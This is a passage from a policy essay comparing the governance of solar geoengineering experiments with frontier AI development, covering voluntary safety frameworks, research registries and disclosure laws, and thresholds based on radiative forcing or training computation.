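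Twelve is still a much better record than Hubert's code achieved, partly because a company writing its own framework can leave out any promise it expects to regret. Frameworks also differ in their terms and in how specific they are, so an outsider can't easily tell which company has promised more. Pausing development is also very expensive, which gives a company a strong incentive to comply only on the surface, a concern Zhang and colleagues take from the researcher Jonas Schuett. Schuett proposes an internal audit team to check whether the company keeps its word.

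### How the promises held

In February 2026 Anthropic revised its framework and dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. It cited collective action problems: one company's restraint achieves little if others continue development. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

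Anthropic makes a serious argument that if a cautious developer stops and a careless one takes its place, the world may be no safer, and the cautious developer loses its influence over how others behave. But competition was foreseeable in 2023, when several companies were already racing to build better models. The original promise was useful because it would apply even when stopping would hurt the company. A promise to pause only with a comfortable lead does not cover a close race, which is when a company is most tempted to cut corners.

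METR's policy director, whose organisation had helped design the original framework, called the revision "more evidence that society is not prepared" for catastrophic risks from AI. He also worried that without a clear line, danger could rise gradually and nobody would react. The revision is also awkward to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, which Anthropic had signed. Anthropic could answer that signatories set their own thresholds, but this also means that the commitments fixed little in advance.

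Anthropic's approach had some merit because it changed a published document, so anyone could compare the two versions and criticise the difference. A company that had never written the promise down could have abandoned it unnoticed. But public exposure is a weak penalty when nobody can impose a further one.

The next large voluntary agreement was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit (2026) in *'Robust Internal Control'*, but it is not legally enforceable.

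It is too early to know whether the companies will keep to the accord. An external auditor would strengthen a framework that a company writes and checks itself. An accord without legal force may still create some pressure, because a president can informally reward or embarrass a company. But that pressure depends on the president staying interested, and a company can't be sure that the next president will be.

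### Who can withhold something from an AI company?

Much of this record fits the explanation that a voluntary code binds people only when an outsider can withhold something they need. Academic scientists usually cannot do an experiment without a grant, and Britain's research councils made funding for the outdoor test in SPICE, the balloon-and-hose project, depend on five criteria. Scientists also need a university for a job and a laboratory, and its ethics board can refuse a study.

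Researchers also need journals, because publications bring jobs and further grants. This gave medical journal editors leverage over clinical trials, although they had no legal authority. In 2005 a committee of editors began to require researchers to register trials in a public database before enrolling the first patient. Journals that follow the rule won't consider a paper on an unregistered trial. The National Academies report that these requirements led other countries to set up their own registries.

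People sometimes keep voluntary promises without outside pressure. Geoengineering researchers have mostly shared their data openly without any code forcing them to, and Anthropic tightened its protections in 2025 without outside compulsion. Habit, conviction or concern for reputation can be enough, especially when a promise is easy to keep. An outsider's leverage matters most when a promise becomes hard to keep, and a promise to pause a frontier model while rivals continue is about as hard to keep as any. Companies can also fail to keep easy promises. A large company can easily publish a safety framework, but eight of the Seoul signatories didn't.

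None of these levers has much effect on an AI company that pays for its own training runs, employs its own researchers and can announce results on its own website. Journals had power over drug trials partly because doctors rely on published evidence when they choose a treatment, whereas a business can find out whether a model can write software by trying it.

The same weakness appears within geoengineering when a company does the research. Talati, who sits on ARIA's oversight committee, notes that the agency oversees only the research it funds, which excludes start-ups that raise their money elsewhere. McLaren points out that such companies answer to investors or customers before any code of research ethics. So the difference depends more on who funds the work than on the technology.

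Investors, customers, insurers and staff could in principle take the place of funders, universities and journals. Investors have the most obvious leverage, because frontier AI needs enormous amounts of capital. They could refuse to fund a training run unless the company had completed its safety tests. But investors profit when a model reaches the market quickly, and most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people who own no shares. Investors therefore have good reason to insist on protection against lawsuits and stolen parameters, but less reason to insist on a pause that would help a competitor.

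Customers also have more reason to guard against harm to themselves than harm to others. A bank might refuse to buy a model that leaks its data, but it has much less reason to refuse one that could help a stranger make a weapon. A large buyer such as a government could write a safety framework into its contracts, which would give it leverage if the company needed the business. Ordinary users are too scattered to do the same, and few will read a framework.

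Insurers have a financial incentive to require safety measures because they lose money when things go wrong. Fire insurers can demand sprinklers before they cover a factory, and an AI insurer could demand tests before it covers a model. But the company must first want insurance, which depends on whether a court would make it pay for the harm. The insurer must also be able to estimate the risk, and there are no past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a premium. The largest losses could also exceed anything an insurer could pay.

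Staff may have the most leverage of the four. Frontier developers depend on people with rare skills, and those people often know about a problem before anyone outside does. They can refuse to work on a model, warn a regulator, or leave. But a single resignation changes little if the company can hire a replacement, and employees who own shares lose money from a delay. Staff could probably enforce a framework only by acting together, and only if managers had told them enough to recognise a breach.

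A government can also create a benefit for an outside body to grant or withhold. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government authorise private bodies to certify AI developers. Joining would be voluntary. A developer certified as meeting a heightened standard of care would be protected from tort liability (civil claims for damages) when customers misused its models. Several bodies would compete, so that different methods of oversight could be tested against one another.

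This is a clever answer to the missing lever, but it has drawbacks. People harmed by a customer's misuse would lose a possible claim against the developer. The offer would also attract only developers that expect to lose in court, so it would work poorly wherever liability was weak or uncertain. And if developers can choose among certifiers, some will look for the most lenient. Ball includes safeguards against this, with the government overseeing the certifiers. Their success would depend largely on whether the government was willing to remove a certifier that had become too friendly to its clients.

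### From voluntary code to law

A defender of voluntary codes can reply that they were meant to be only one part of governance. People can test a code before anyone is ready to legislate, and lawmakers can later adopt what works. Hubert built her code from existing legal sources for a similar reason, and the National Academies described codes as a possible foundation for more formal governance.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary. But under Article 55(2) of the EU's AI Act, a company whose general-purpose models pose what the Act calls systemic risk can use the code to show that it meets its binding duties. A company that does not sign must show compliance in another way.

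The code includes much of what companies had already put in their own frameworks. Before placing a model on the market, a signatory writes a safety and security framework that covers weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control and harmful manipulation. The framework sorts risks into tiers according to measurable capabilities, and at least one tier must lie beyond what current models can do. The company also estimates when it might build a model that exceeds the highest tier, so that the authorities have time to prepare. It repeats lighter tests at set points, such as particular amounts of training computation or stages of development. The company has two days to report an incident that causes serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure.

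Zhang and colleagues write that company frameworks informed the European code and later laws in California and New York, which is plausible because the code and laws strongly resemble the frameworks. Companies had shown that they could run such tests and write such plans, which made it harder to argue that the requirements were impossible. The European code is still consistent with the argument about leverage, because a company that doesn't sign it must obey the underlying law without the easier way to prove compliance that the regulator offers signatories.

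Hubert's code has had longer to influence legislation but has influenced it much less. European lawmakers wanted companies to keep developing AI under certain duties, so they needed someone to work out what those duties meant in practice. Many American state legislators who have taken up geoengineering want to ban it, so they have no use for guidance on how to do it responsibly. They often want a ban because they believe a conspiracy theory that aircraft already spray chemicals to control the weather. Tennessee has passed such a ban.

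Law can also come before voluntary frameworks. China has required pre-release security assessments for many public AI services since August 2023, before any of its companies had published a safety framework. These rules mostly address the content that models produce, and Zhang and colleagues recommend also requiring companies to test for catastrophic risks and maintain a framework. Their proposal borrows from voluntary practice abroad, so lawmakers may be able to draw on a code that companies in their own country never adopted.

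California's law, in force since 1 January 2026, requires every large frontier developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to one million dollars. New York's similar law takes effect a year later and allows penalties of up to three million dollars for repeated violations. These sums are small for a company that can afford a frontier training run, although a public finding that it broke the law might harm it more than the fine.

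A larger weakness is that the company still writes the framework. Less than two months after California's law took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. A duty to follow a framework does not by itself prevent the company from rewriting it, and a regulator cannot enforce a promise that the company has removed. European regulators have a firmer basis for objecting, because the code of practice sets out what a signatory's framework should contain. A company that removed one of those parts would have to show in some other way that it still met its duties under the Act.

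## Registries and disclosure rules

Nobody can hold a company or laboratory to a promise about its research without knowing what research it is doing. The simplest remedy is to require it to report that research. In the United States, a reporting requirement covers solar geoengineering almost by accident, through a law on rainmaking from the early 1970s. Lawmakers have written several newer reporting requirements specifically for AI.

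People often confuse registries, disclosure duties, incident reports and permits. A registry is a list of projects that others can consult. A disclosure duty obliges someone to supply information, either to the public or only to a regulator. An incident report describes something that has gone wrong. A permit is official permission to do work that would otherwise be illegal.

A rule that a team must tell an agency about a balloon launch ten days ahead is a disclosure duty. If the agency posts the notice online, the posting is a registry entry. If the balloon comes down on a motorway and the team tells the agency, that is an incident report. The team needs a permit only if the agency can stop the launch by refusing consent.

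### A rainmaking law meets sulphur balloons

American cloud seeding experiments began in the 1940s. In cloud seeding, an aircraft or ground station releases particles, usually silver iodide, into clouds to produce more rain or snow. Congress passed the Weather Modification Reporting Act in December 1971 so that the government would know who was doing this and where. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) collects the reports.

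The detailed rules are in Part 908 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2012). They apply to individuals, companies, universities, and state and local governments, but not to people working for the federal government. An activity is reportable if someone does it intending to change the composition, behaviour or dynamics of the atmosphere. A team that uses sea salt to brighten clouds must therefore report it, but the operator of a cargo ship doesn't have to report that its exhaust brightens them. The rules exempt religious ceremonies meant to change the weather and frost protection on farms.

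NOAA must receive an initial report at least ten days before the activity starts. If a project is still running on 1 January, the operator must file an interim report within 45 days. Every project also requires a final report within 45 days of finishing. If plans change, or an earlier report turns out to be materially wrong, the operator must write to NOAA immediately.

NOAA's *Initial Report on Weather Modification Activities* is a one-page form. The operator enters the dates, the purpose, the sponsor, the equipment and materials, and the person who keeps the logbooks, and attaches a map of the target area and an untreated control area. Three yes-or-no questions cover safety and the environment. Later reports add the days and hours of operation and the total amount of material used. Anyone who knowingly and wilfully breaks the rules faces a fine of up to $10,000 on conviction. Operators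 must disclose their projects for the registry, but NOAA has no power to refuse a project.

In *Weather Modification* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how well this works. GAO checked a random sample of 111 of the 1,084 files in NOAA's public database and estimated that 78 per cent of initial reports had at least one error or omission, and that about a third had no map. Four of the ten states it examined had publicly reported activities that were missing from the database. NOAA had no written guidance for reviewing reports, did not look for missing ones and had never imposed a fine. One state official told GAO that operators had "no reason to report".

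Only four of the 1,084 files concerned solar geoengineering. NOAA had not labelled any of them as such, instead filing them under headings such as "marine boundary layer" or leaving the heading blank. The forms have hardly changed since 1974. Operators told GAO they did not know what to enter as a target area for an activity meant to cool a whole region or the planet. A stratospheric release with global effects also leaves no untreated area to serve as a control.

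Since 1976, US reporting rules have covered releases that alter how the Earth or its clouds exchange solar radiation, though they do not explicitly mention geoengineering. NOAA's *Weather Modification Project Reports*, the page that hosts the database, now lists solar radiation management experiments as reportable. Friends of the Earth (2024), an environmental campaign group, criticizes the rules for not mentioning geoengineering and claims that many geoengineering activities in the United States have gone unreported. The legal duty was fairly clear, but GAO found one solar geoengineering operator that learned of the law only when NOAA wrote to ask for reports on what it had already done.

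The most public test of the law has been Make Sunsets, a company that sells "cooling credits" for releasing sulphur dioxide. SRM360's *Make Sunsets* reports that the company has launched more than 160 balloons since February 2023, carrying over 140 kilograms of the gas. Weather Modification History, a website that collects documents, cites an initial report that the company filed with NOAA in 2023. Yet in April 2025 the EPA, the federal environmental regulator, announced that it was unclear where the balloons were launched or where the gas came from, and demanded answers within 30 days. GAO later learned that some EPA officials had not known about NOAA's database before they began preparing the demand.

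This is partly because one report can cover a whole series of launches, while the details of each flight stay in the operator's logbook. But the episode also shows that a registry achieves little if the officials who might act on it don't know it exists.

Publication is also slow. NOAA says reports usually appear within two months after the fiscal quarter ends, so a notice filed in early January may not be public until the end of May. The ten days' warning goes to the agency, and people living near a launch site may read about the launch months afterwards.

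### Proposals for a better registry

A national law cannot provide a full record of research worldwide. *Advancing Public Climate Engineering Disclosure* (Gordon, Kumble and Livingston, 2018) proposed a global public registry of research, funding, permits and results for both carbon dioxide removal and solar geoengineering, and set out three ways to fill it.

Under fully voluntary reporting, researchers would take part because they thought it useful or because colleagues expected it. Such a system could cover every country and technique, but someone would have to compare the entries with actual activity to find out who was not reporting. Governments could instead reward disclosure with tax benefits, regulatory relief or access to national laboratories. The US Department of Energy ran a scheme of this type for greenhouse gas emissions from 1994 to 2009. Mandatory reporting would be the strongest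 option in principle, but it would probably begin country by country, so companies could avoid it by moving. The proposed model for a mandatory system was the clearing-house for genetically modified organisms under the Cartagena Protocol, to which 171 countries must report.

Gordon and colleagues left open who would run the registry, how anyone would verify an entry and what would count as climate engineering. The definition greatly affects the count. GAO cites a tally by the Center for International Environmental Law of nearly 600 outdoor geoengineering trials proposed since 1971, but a list limited to sunlight reflection would be far shorter.

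The National Academies proposed a research programme that included a public registry, mainly for transparency. The committee listed the registry separately from permits and the code of conduct, which is sensible because registering an experiment does not ensure that it is well designed.

No government or treaty body has built the global registry, but outside groups have compiled lists. SRM360's *Outdoor Experiments Tracker* covers completed, ongoing, planned and cancelled experiments, and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences refers readers to a map kept by Geoengineering Monitor, a project of groups opposed to the technology. These are easier to use than NOAA's scanned forms. But no one has to report to them, so they have the least information about the actors who most want privacy. SRM360, for example, lists the purpose of the company Stardust's work as "undisclosed". In February 2026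 the AGU (2026) and partner organisations announced a platform with voluntary tools for institutions to show how they make decisions and manage risks, which may encourage disclosure but does not create a registry.

### What AI developers have to report

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring advance notice of a training run. Under Article 52, a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model meets, or will meet, the test for systemic risk. A model is presumed to meet the test if its training uses more than a set amount of computation. According to the Act's preamble, companies allocate computing resources in advance, so they can know before training ends that a model will qualify.

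The public sees much less than the Commission. The Commission must publish a list of the models with systemic risk, and each developer must publish a summary of the content it used for training. Regulators receive the technical documentation on request, including the computation, training time and energy use, and they also receive reports of serious incidents. A separate EU database is meant for high-risk applications of AI, such as software for choosing job applicants, and not for research.

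California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework. It also requires a transparency report when a company releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report describes the model's intended uses and restrictions, and large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators were involved. The law does not require companies to announce training runs.

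SB 53 covers some work that the public never sees. Large developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These submissions are exempt from public records requests, and the public will receive only an anonymised annual summary.

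New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to register with the state from November 2026, before the Act's main duties begin in January 2027. The registry will list developers but not their training runs. Companies must also report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours.

China requires security assessments for public AI services under a system that the government calls filing but that works much more like a permit. A company whose service could influence public opinion submits the assessment and other documents to the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. Officials can test the model and send the application back. The regulator publishes each approved service's name, company, region and date, and had listed 302 services by the end of 2024. Training data records and test results stay with officials. The rules don't cover models that a company uses only for its own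 research or internal work.

The United States briefly had an AI rule that was closer to the weather law's ten-day notice. In October 2023, President Biden ordered companies to tell the Commerce Department, which includes NOAA, about planned and ongoing training of very large models and to share their safety test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. None of the remaining laws creates a public list of planned training runs.

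### Two registry entries

Filling in the same form for both fields makes the difference between them clearer. In the example below, a university team releases a balloon carrying one kilogram of sulphur dioxide, close to the average for Make Sunsets' launches, and an invented company carries out a training run. The marks show what the team or company could honestly enter for each item ten days beforehand.

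| Field | Balloon release | Training run |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible party | University team and its funder (known) | Developer (known) |
| Purpose | Measure how the gas spreads (known) | Build a general-purpose model (known, but it reveals little about later uses) |
| Start | 10 May 2027 (known, if the weather holds) | 10 May 2027 (known) |
| End | Same day (known) | August for pretraining (estimate); later training has no fixed end (unknown) |
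| Place | Launch site in Nevada (known); drift of the gas (estimate) | Data centre in Texas (known); location of later copies (unknown) |
| Quantity | 1 kg of sulphur dioxide (known) | 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for pretraining (estimate); later training (unknown) |
| Effects | No measurable cooling (estimate, with high confidence) | Dangerous abilities (unknown until tested) |
| Safeguards | Tracking device and flight-safety plan (known) | Test plan (known); protections the results will call for (unknown) |
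| Later use | None (known) | Staff first, then perhaps customers (estimate); number of copies (unknown) |

The team can complete almost the whole balloon entry before launch and finishes it afterwards by adding the amount actually released and any faults. The company can fill in the first few rows of its entry just as confidently, but the rows that matter most for safety are blank or guesses.

Registry entries can also go out of date quickly. Suppose a company registers a training run in May. By September it may have trained the model further on programming tasks, made a smaller version from it and put thousands of copies to work on the company's own software. The entry would still describe only the original run, in a single building. NOAA's rules require a supplemental report when plans change. Cloud seeders need to file these only occasionally, but for an AI developer they would make up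 most of the record.

An AI registry should therefore track the model rather than the training run. The company would open an entry when it committed the computing resources and update it after the main tests for dangerous abilities, before staff began to use the model widely, and before any release. It would also report any theft of the model, or later training that changed the test results. The rules would need to state how much a model must change to count as a new one, and California's phrase "substantially modified" is open to interpretation. If the company published the parameters, the registry could record the publication date but could not track the copies.

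Advance notice would still be useful. A regulator that knew in May that a large training run had begun could ask for the test plan in June, rather than first learning of the model when it was announced. But notice before training cannot replace a report before internal use, because developers learn about a model's dangers between those two points.

### Trade secrets, thieves and protesters

Companies object that disclosure gives away valuable information. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size and training computation from the technical report, citing competition as well as safety. The objection is partly valid, because a rival who knew a training run's start date and amount of computation could estimate when to expect a stronger product. NOAA officials had heard that some cloud seeders may have filed incomplete reports to protect proprietary methods, but they could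 not confirm it.

Giving regulators more information than the public addresses most concerns about trade secrets. Under the weather modification rules, NOAA can keep trade secrets from the public, but it gives them to other federal agencies on request and must disclose them if public health or safety requires it. An AI regulator could likewise receive the computation figure immediately and publish it after the model's release, when the figure has lost most of its commercial value. SB 53 lets a company remove trade secrets from what it publishes if it describes the type of information removed, gives its reasons and keeps the full version for five years. The weakness is that the company makes the first decision about what is secret.

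Security is a harder problem, because a complete file on a dangerous model would be useful to a thief, and giving it only to a regulator creates a second place to steal it from. Under the weather modification rules, NOAA does not collect operators' detailed logs, but for three years it may inspect and copy them, only where the operator normally keeps them. An AI regulator could similarly hold a short entry and examine successful attacks or weapons-related test results on the company's premises. It would need inspectors who could understand that material.

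Scientists also fear that a public registry entry would let opponents find out when and where an experiment will take place. This risk is real, particularly when conspiracy theories about aircraft could endanger field staff. It may justify withholding the exact launch site until shortly beforehand, but not hiding the project. People near an experiment are entitled to object to it, and they may object more if they feel deceived.

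Reporting only to a federal regulator did not keep one of the best-known American geoengineering experiments from being halted. In a letter to NOAA, the House Science Committee (2026) accepted that the University of Washington had properly reported its marine cloud brightening test in Alameda, California. The city still stopped the test, saying it had not been told the project's full scope. Fear of local protest is a weaker objection to disclosure for AI, since a training run releases nothing into the neighbourhood.

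The most damaging complaint about registries is that they produce paperwork without consequences, and NOAA's record largely supports it. The burden is at least small, since NOAA's 2021 notice, *Weather Modification Activities Reports*, estimates that reporting takes about 30 respondents a combined 50 hours a year. The archive is poor, but it has had some use. *Structured dataset of reported cloud seeding activities in the United States (2000–2025)* used a language model to turn NOAA's reports into data that others can analyse, and GAO could measure the archive's errors only because the files were public.

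NOAA lacked anyone whose job was to read the reports and act on them. It has no dedicated budget for the task, and it published its last summary of activities in 1989. When GAO described NOAA as overseeing weather modification, NOAA asked for a correction because it oversees only the reporting. An AI registry could easily have the same problem if a legislature created a duty to report but did not pay for staff. At a minimum, officials would have to reject incomplete entries, question inconsistent ones and penalise companies for failing to file, which is much easier to prove than a failure to take reasonable care.

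AI registries would also need a way to find missing entries. A kilogram of sulphur dioxide is hard to detect from outside. A frontier training run needs a very large data centre, but an outside observer cannot tell whether its chips are being used to train a model or to answer customers' questions. NOAA's weather modification rules require equipment sellers to keep records for three years of who bought equipment and how much, so that NOAA can compare the buyers with the operators who reported. The obvious AI counterpart is to require companies that rent out large amounts of computing power to record their customers. California's legislature passed such a requirement in 2024 as part of SB 1047, but the governor vetoed the bill. The requirement would not have covered developers that train models in their own data centres.

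## Thresholds of scale, computing power and capability

A registry would give one entry each to a balloon carrying a kilogram of gas and a fleet of aircraft carrying a million tons, but few people would want the same rules for both. Rules usually get stricter as experiments get larger, so someone has to decide which experiments count as large. Two researchers proposed numerical thresholds for solar geoengineering in 2013. For AI, lawmakers have mostly relied on the amount of computation in a training run, while companies use levels of dangerous capability.

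### Two limits and a gap

By 2013 several expert groups had agreed that larger geoengineering experiments needed more control, but none had said what counted as large. A 2010 decision under the UN biodiversity treaty made an exception for small-scale research (Salata Institute, 2024), but the decision was not legally binding and gave no figure for "small".

Edward Parson, a law professor at UCLA, and David Keith, a Harvard physicist, suggested two numerical thresholds in *End the Deadlock on Governance of Geoengineering Research* (2013). Keith was developing a stratospheric experiment, as the paper discloses, so he had an interest in rules that would allow small tests.

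Both figures are amounts of radiative forcing, a change in the Earth's energy balance in watts per square metre (W/m²), averaged over the whole planet and a full year:

global annual forcing = local forcing × (area affected ÷ area of the Earth) × (duration ÷ one year)

A plume that reflects a lot of sunlight over a few square kilometres for an afternoon hardly changes this average.

The upper limit was about 10⁻² W/m². Scientists would declare that interventions above it served no present scientific purpose, and governments would promise not to conduct, fund or allow them. Parson explained in Legal Planet's *Climate engineering* (2013) that this was about a hundredth of the forcing that human activity had already added, and about the smallest change that a decade or so of climate monitoring could detect. The moratorium would not be permanent, because the world might one day need the technology,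 but it had to be firm enough to reassure people that small tests would not gradually lead to deployment.

Research could proceed below the lower limit, which was about 10⁻⁶ W/m². Parson and Keith pointed out that common commercial activities disturb the environment more than this. Researchers would still have to obey environmental and safety law, announce their plans in a registry and publish their results. They would also have to follow the same best-practice rules wherever they worked, so that nobody could gain by moving to a lenient country.

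The two limits are a factor of 10,000 apart, and Parson and Keith proposed nothing for experiments between them. They thought that few scientists would want to work at that scale soon, and that experiments below the lower limit and above the upper one needed rules most urgently. They presented the proposal as a bargain in which supporters of research would get small experiments and opponents would get a moratorium on large ones.

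### What a ton of sulphur does

POST instead sorts experiments by mass, with upper limits of one ton for its small class and 1,000 tonnes for its intermediate class. Mass is easy to check, but anyone comparing it with the 2013 limits must first convert it into forcing.

A climate model can supply the conversion factor. Kleinschmitt, Boucher and Platt (2018), in *Sensitivity of the radiative forcing by stratospheric sulfur geoengineering*, simulated the steady injection of sulphur dioxide near the equator. Injecting 20 million tonnes of sulphur a year produced a cooling effect of about 1.9 W/m², so for each tonne:

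1.9 W/m² ÷ 20,000,000 ≈ 1 × 10⁻⁷ W/m²

This comes from a continuous programme, but it also roughly applies to a single release. The particles in the model lasted about ten months, so one tonne has most of its effect within a year.

| Sulphur released | Approximate forcing (W/m²) | Compared with the 2013 limits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kilogram | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10,000 times below the lower limit |
| 1 tonne | 10⁻⁷ | 10 times below the lower limit |
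| 10 tonnes | 10⁻⁶ | At the lower limit |
| 1,000 tonnes | 10⁻⁴ | 100 times above the lower limit, 100 times below the upper |
| 100,000 tonnes | 10⁻² | At the upper limit |

These are order-of-magnitude figures. Sulphur dioxide is half sulphur by weight, so a tonne of the gas would have half the effect shown. But sulphur cools more per tonne in small amounts. In a large programme the particles collide and grow, and bigger particles reflect less sunlight for their weight while still trapping heat. Kleinschmitt and colleagues' results imply that a tonne cooled up to about seven times as much at an injection rate of 2 million tonnes a year as at 20 million. Yu, Luo and Nair (2026), in *Higher efficacy of SO2 and accumulation mode-H2SO4 stratospheric aerosol injection*, compared 14 models and found that the highest estimates of forcing per unit of sulphur were 2.5 to 3 times the lowest. A one-tonne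 release is therefore probably below the lower limit but might be close to it, while a one-kilogram release is far below it on any of these assumptions.

In *G6-1.5K-SAI and G6sulfur*, Lee, Visioni and colleagues (2026) report that four climate models cooled the planet by about 0.11°C for every million tonnes of sulphur dioxide injected per year. A rough estimate from that rate is that one tonne released every year for decades would cool the planet by about a ten-millionth of a degree. Lee and colleagues warn that the models could agree and still be wrong, because they represent particles in similar ways. Even a large error, though, would leave the cooling far too small to measure.

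POST's small class thus fits fairly well under the lower limit, but the top of its intermediate class is exactly in the middle of the gap on a logarithmic scale. Leaving the gap empty was reasonable in 2013, when hardly anyone was planning experiments of that size, but it is harder to defend now. *Differentiating Solar Radiation Modification Field Experiments* (Redmond Roche, Hernandez-Galindo and colleagues, 2026) describes fourteen plausible experiments and argues that many belong in a "gray zone", where the scientific value is high but governance is underdeveloped. It sorts experiments into near, intermediate and distant phases, partly according to whether existing rules could deal with them.

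The moratorium's upper limit would rule out the experiments that could measure how the climate responds. At a March 2014 workshop that Keith helped to run, researchers proposed eight field experiments, the smallest of which would release less than a kilogram of material. But Keith, Duren and MacMartin write in *Field experiments on solar geoengineering* (2014) that a test of the climate's response might need 0.1 W/m² for a decade, which is ten times the upper limit. The moratorium was probably meant to exclude such tests, since Keith, Duren and MacMartin concede that they might be hard to distinguish from gradual deployment.

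Mass is a poorer guide to an experiment's size in marine cloud brightening, because the same amount of salt can brighten one cloud a great deal and another hardly at all. *Defining Scales of Field Studies and Experiments to Assess Marine Cloud Brightening* (Doherty, Diamond and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines size by an experiment's area, duration and effect on the energy balance. SilverLining, a group that promotes such research, summarises the scheme in *A Framework for Sunlight Reflection Field Research* as having six stages. The first tracks salt particles for a few hundred metres downwind, and the last would spray several plumes over a region of about 100 by 100 kilometres.

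Suppose an experiment of that last kind reflected an extra 10 W/m² over the whole region for 30 days. The region covers about one part in 51,000 of the Earth's surface, so the global annual forcing would be about 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ W/m². That is sixteen times the lower limit but less than one six-hundredth of the upper one. SilverLining says this largest stage should have no measurable effect on regional temperature or weather, so crossing the lower limit is a reason for closer scrutiny rather than evidence of harm.

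### What forcing leaves out

Clive Hamilton, an Australian professor of public ethics, thought Parson and Keith had measured the wrong thing. In *Geoengineering*, Hamilton (2013) argued that the main risks of this research are social and political. The technology may become hard to stop once enough scientists, companies and politicians have a stake in it. The prospect of a technical remedy may also weaken governments' resolve to cut emissions. A handful of projects could together change the politics of climate change even if each stayed below the lower limit.

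Hamilton somewhat understates the proposal when he calls the regime for small experiments self-regulation, because Parson and Keith wanted governments to enforce the disclosure rules. But later events support his main point. Opponents blocked Harvard's planned release of a few kilograms, even though it would have been thousands of times below the lower limit if its material cooled about as well as sulphur. Political effects also don't add up the way physical effects do. It would take 10,000 experiments at the lower limit in one year to reach the upper one, but the first experiment in a country may matter more politically than the next hundred.

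An alternative is to regulate experiments by their purpose. Parson and Keith had already objected that this would give scientists a reason to disguise what they were doing. Such a rule would also restrict a kilogram of sulphur from a research balloon while ignoring larger emissions from ordinary aircraft. This is a good argument for using forcing to decide whether an experiment is physically safe, but it does not resolve Hamilton's objection, because people who object to a tiny release are usually objecting to its purpose.

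### Counting computation

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The count includes pretraining, later fine-tuning and the computation used to generate artificial training data. A company can argue that its model should be exempt even though it is above the threshold, and the European Commission can designate a model that is below it. California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, as did President Biden's 2023 executive order. The order set a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, because a much smaller model of that kind might help someone design a pathogen.

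A compute threshold, like a limit on mass, is attractive because a developer can calculate the figure beforehand. The 200-billion-parameter model described earlier, at 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would cross the European threshold before anyone had tested it. A high threshold also exempts almost all universities and small companies.

But models don't change in any special way when their training compute reaches 10²⁵ FLOP. When the EU's negotiators chose this threshold in late 2023, it separated a few of the largest models, such as GPT-4, from the rest. Parson and Keith could base their upper limit on the smallest effect that monitoring would detect, but the EU had no comparable measurement to base its threshold on.

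Compute thresholds also have a problem like the one Hamilton described. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek, 2024), R1's base model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb given earlier puts its training compute at about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the European threshold. Yet R1's release helped cut the chip maker Nvidia's market value by nearly $600 billion in one day and strengthened the belief that America and China were in a close race.

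### How fast a compute threshold goes out of date

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, through better data, model designs and training methods. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor *r* each year, then after *t* years it is:

computation needed = starting computation ÷ *r*ᵗ

The table applies this to an ability that at first takes exactly 10²⁵ FLOP.

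| Years later | Threefold fall each year | Sixfold fall each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²³ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²³ | 4.6 × 10²² |

After two years, a developer could build the same ability with a ninth of the computation if the amount needed falls threefold a year, or a thirty-sixth if it falls sixfold. Either amount would be well under the threshold. The computation needed for a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, enough to reach California's threshold, would fall below the European one in about 25 months at the threefold rate and 15 months at the sixfold rate.

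Some evidence supports the threefold rate. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, which is a factor of 2.8 a year. Their range was five to fourteen months, or a factor of roughly 5.3 to 1.8 a year, so a sixfold rate is slightly above the range. However, they measured how well models predict text, and nobody knows whether the computation needed for a particular dangerous ability falls at the same rate.

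Lawmakers could respond by lowering the threshold regularly, but whether they should depends on its purpose. A threshold meant to cover every model with a certain dangerous ability should fall over time, while one meant to cover only the most advanced developers should rise, because those developers use more computation each year and older methods become commonplace. A single threshold cannot do both, and a legislature that has not chosen between these aims will have trouble updating it.

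Limits on sulphur are subject to a mild version of the same drift. Yu and colleagues found in two models that injecting sulphuric acid droplets of a suitable size, instead of sulphur dioxide, gave about 55 to 75 per cent more forcing per tonne. A limit written in tonnes would become somewhat too lenient if engineers adopted that method. But this is a single improvement of less than a factor of two, and Parson and Keith avoided the problem by writing their limits in terms of forcing, the effect itself. To do the same, AI lawmakers would need to write thresholds in terms of capability.

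### Setting a line at an ability

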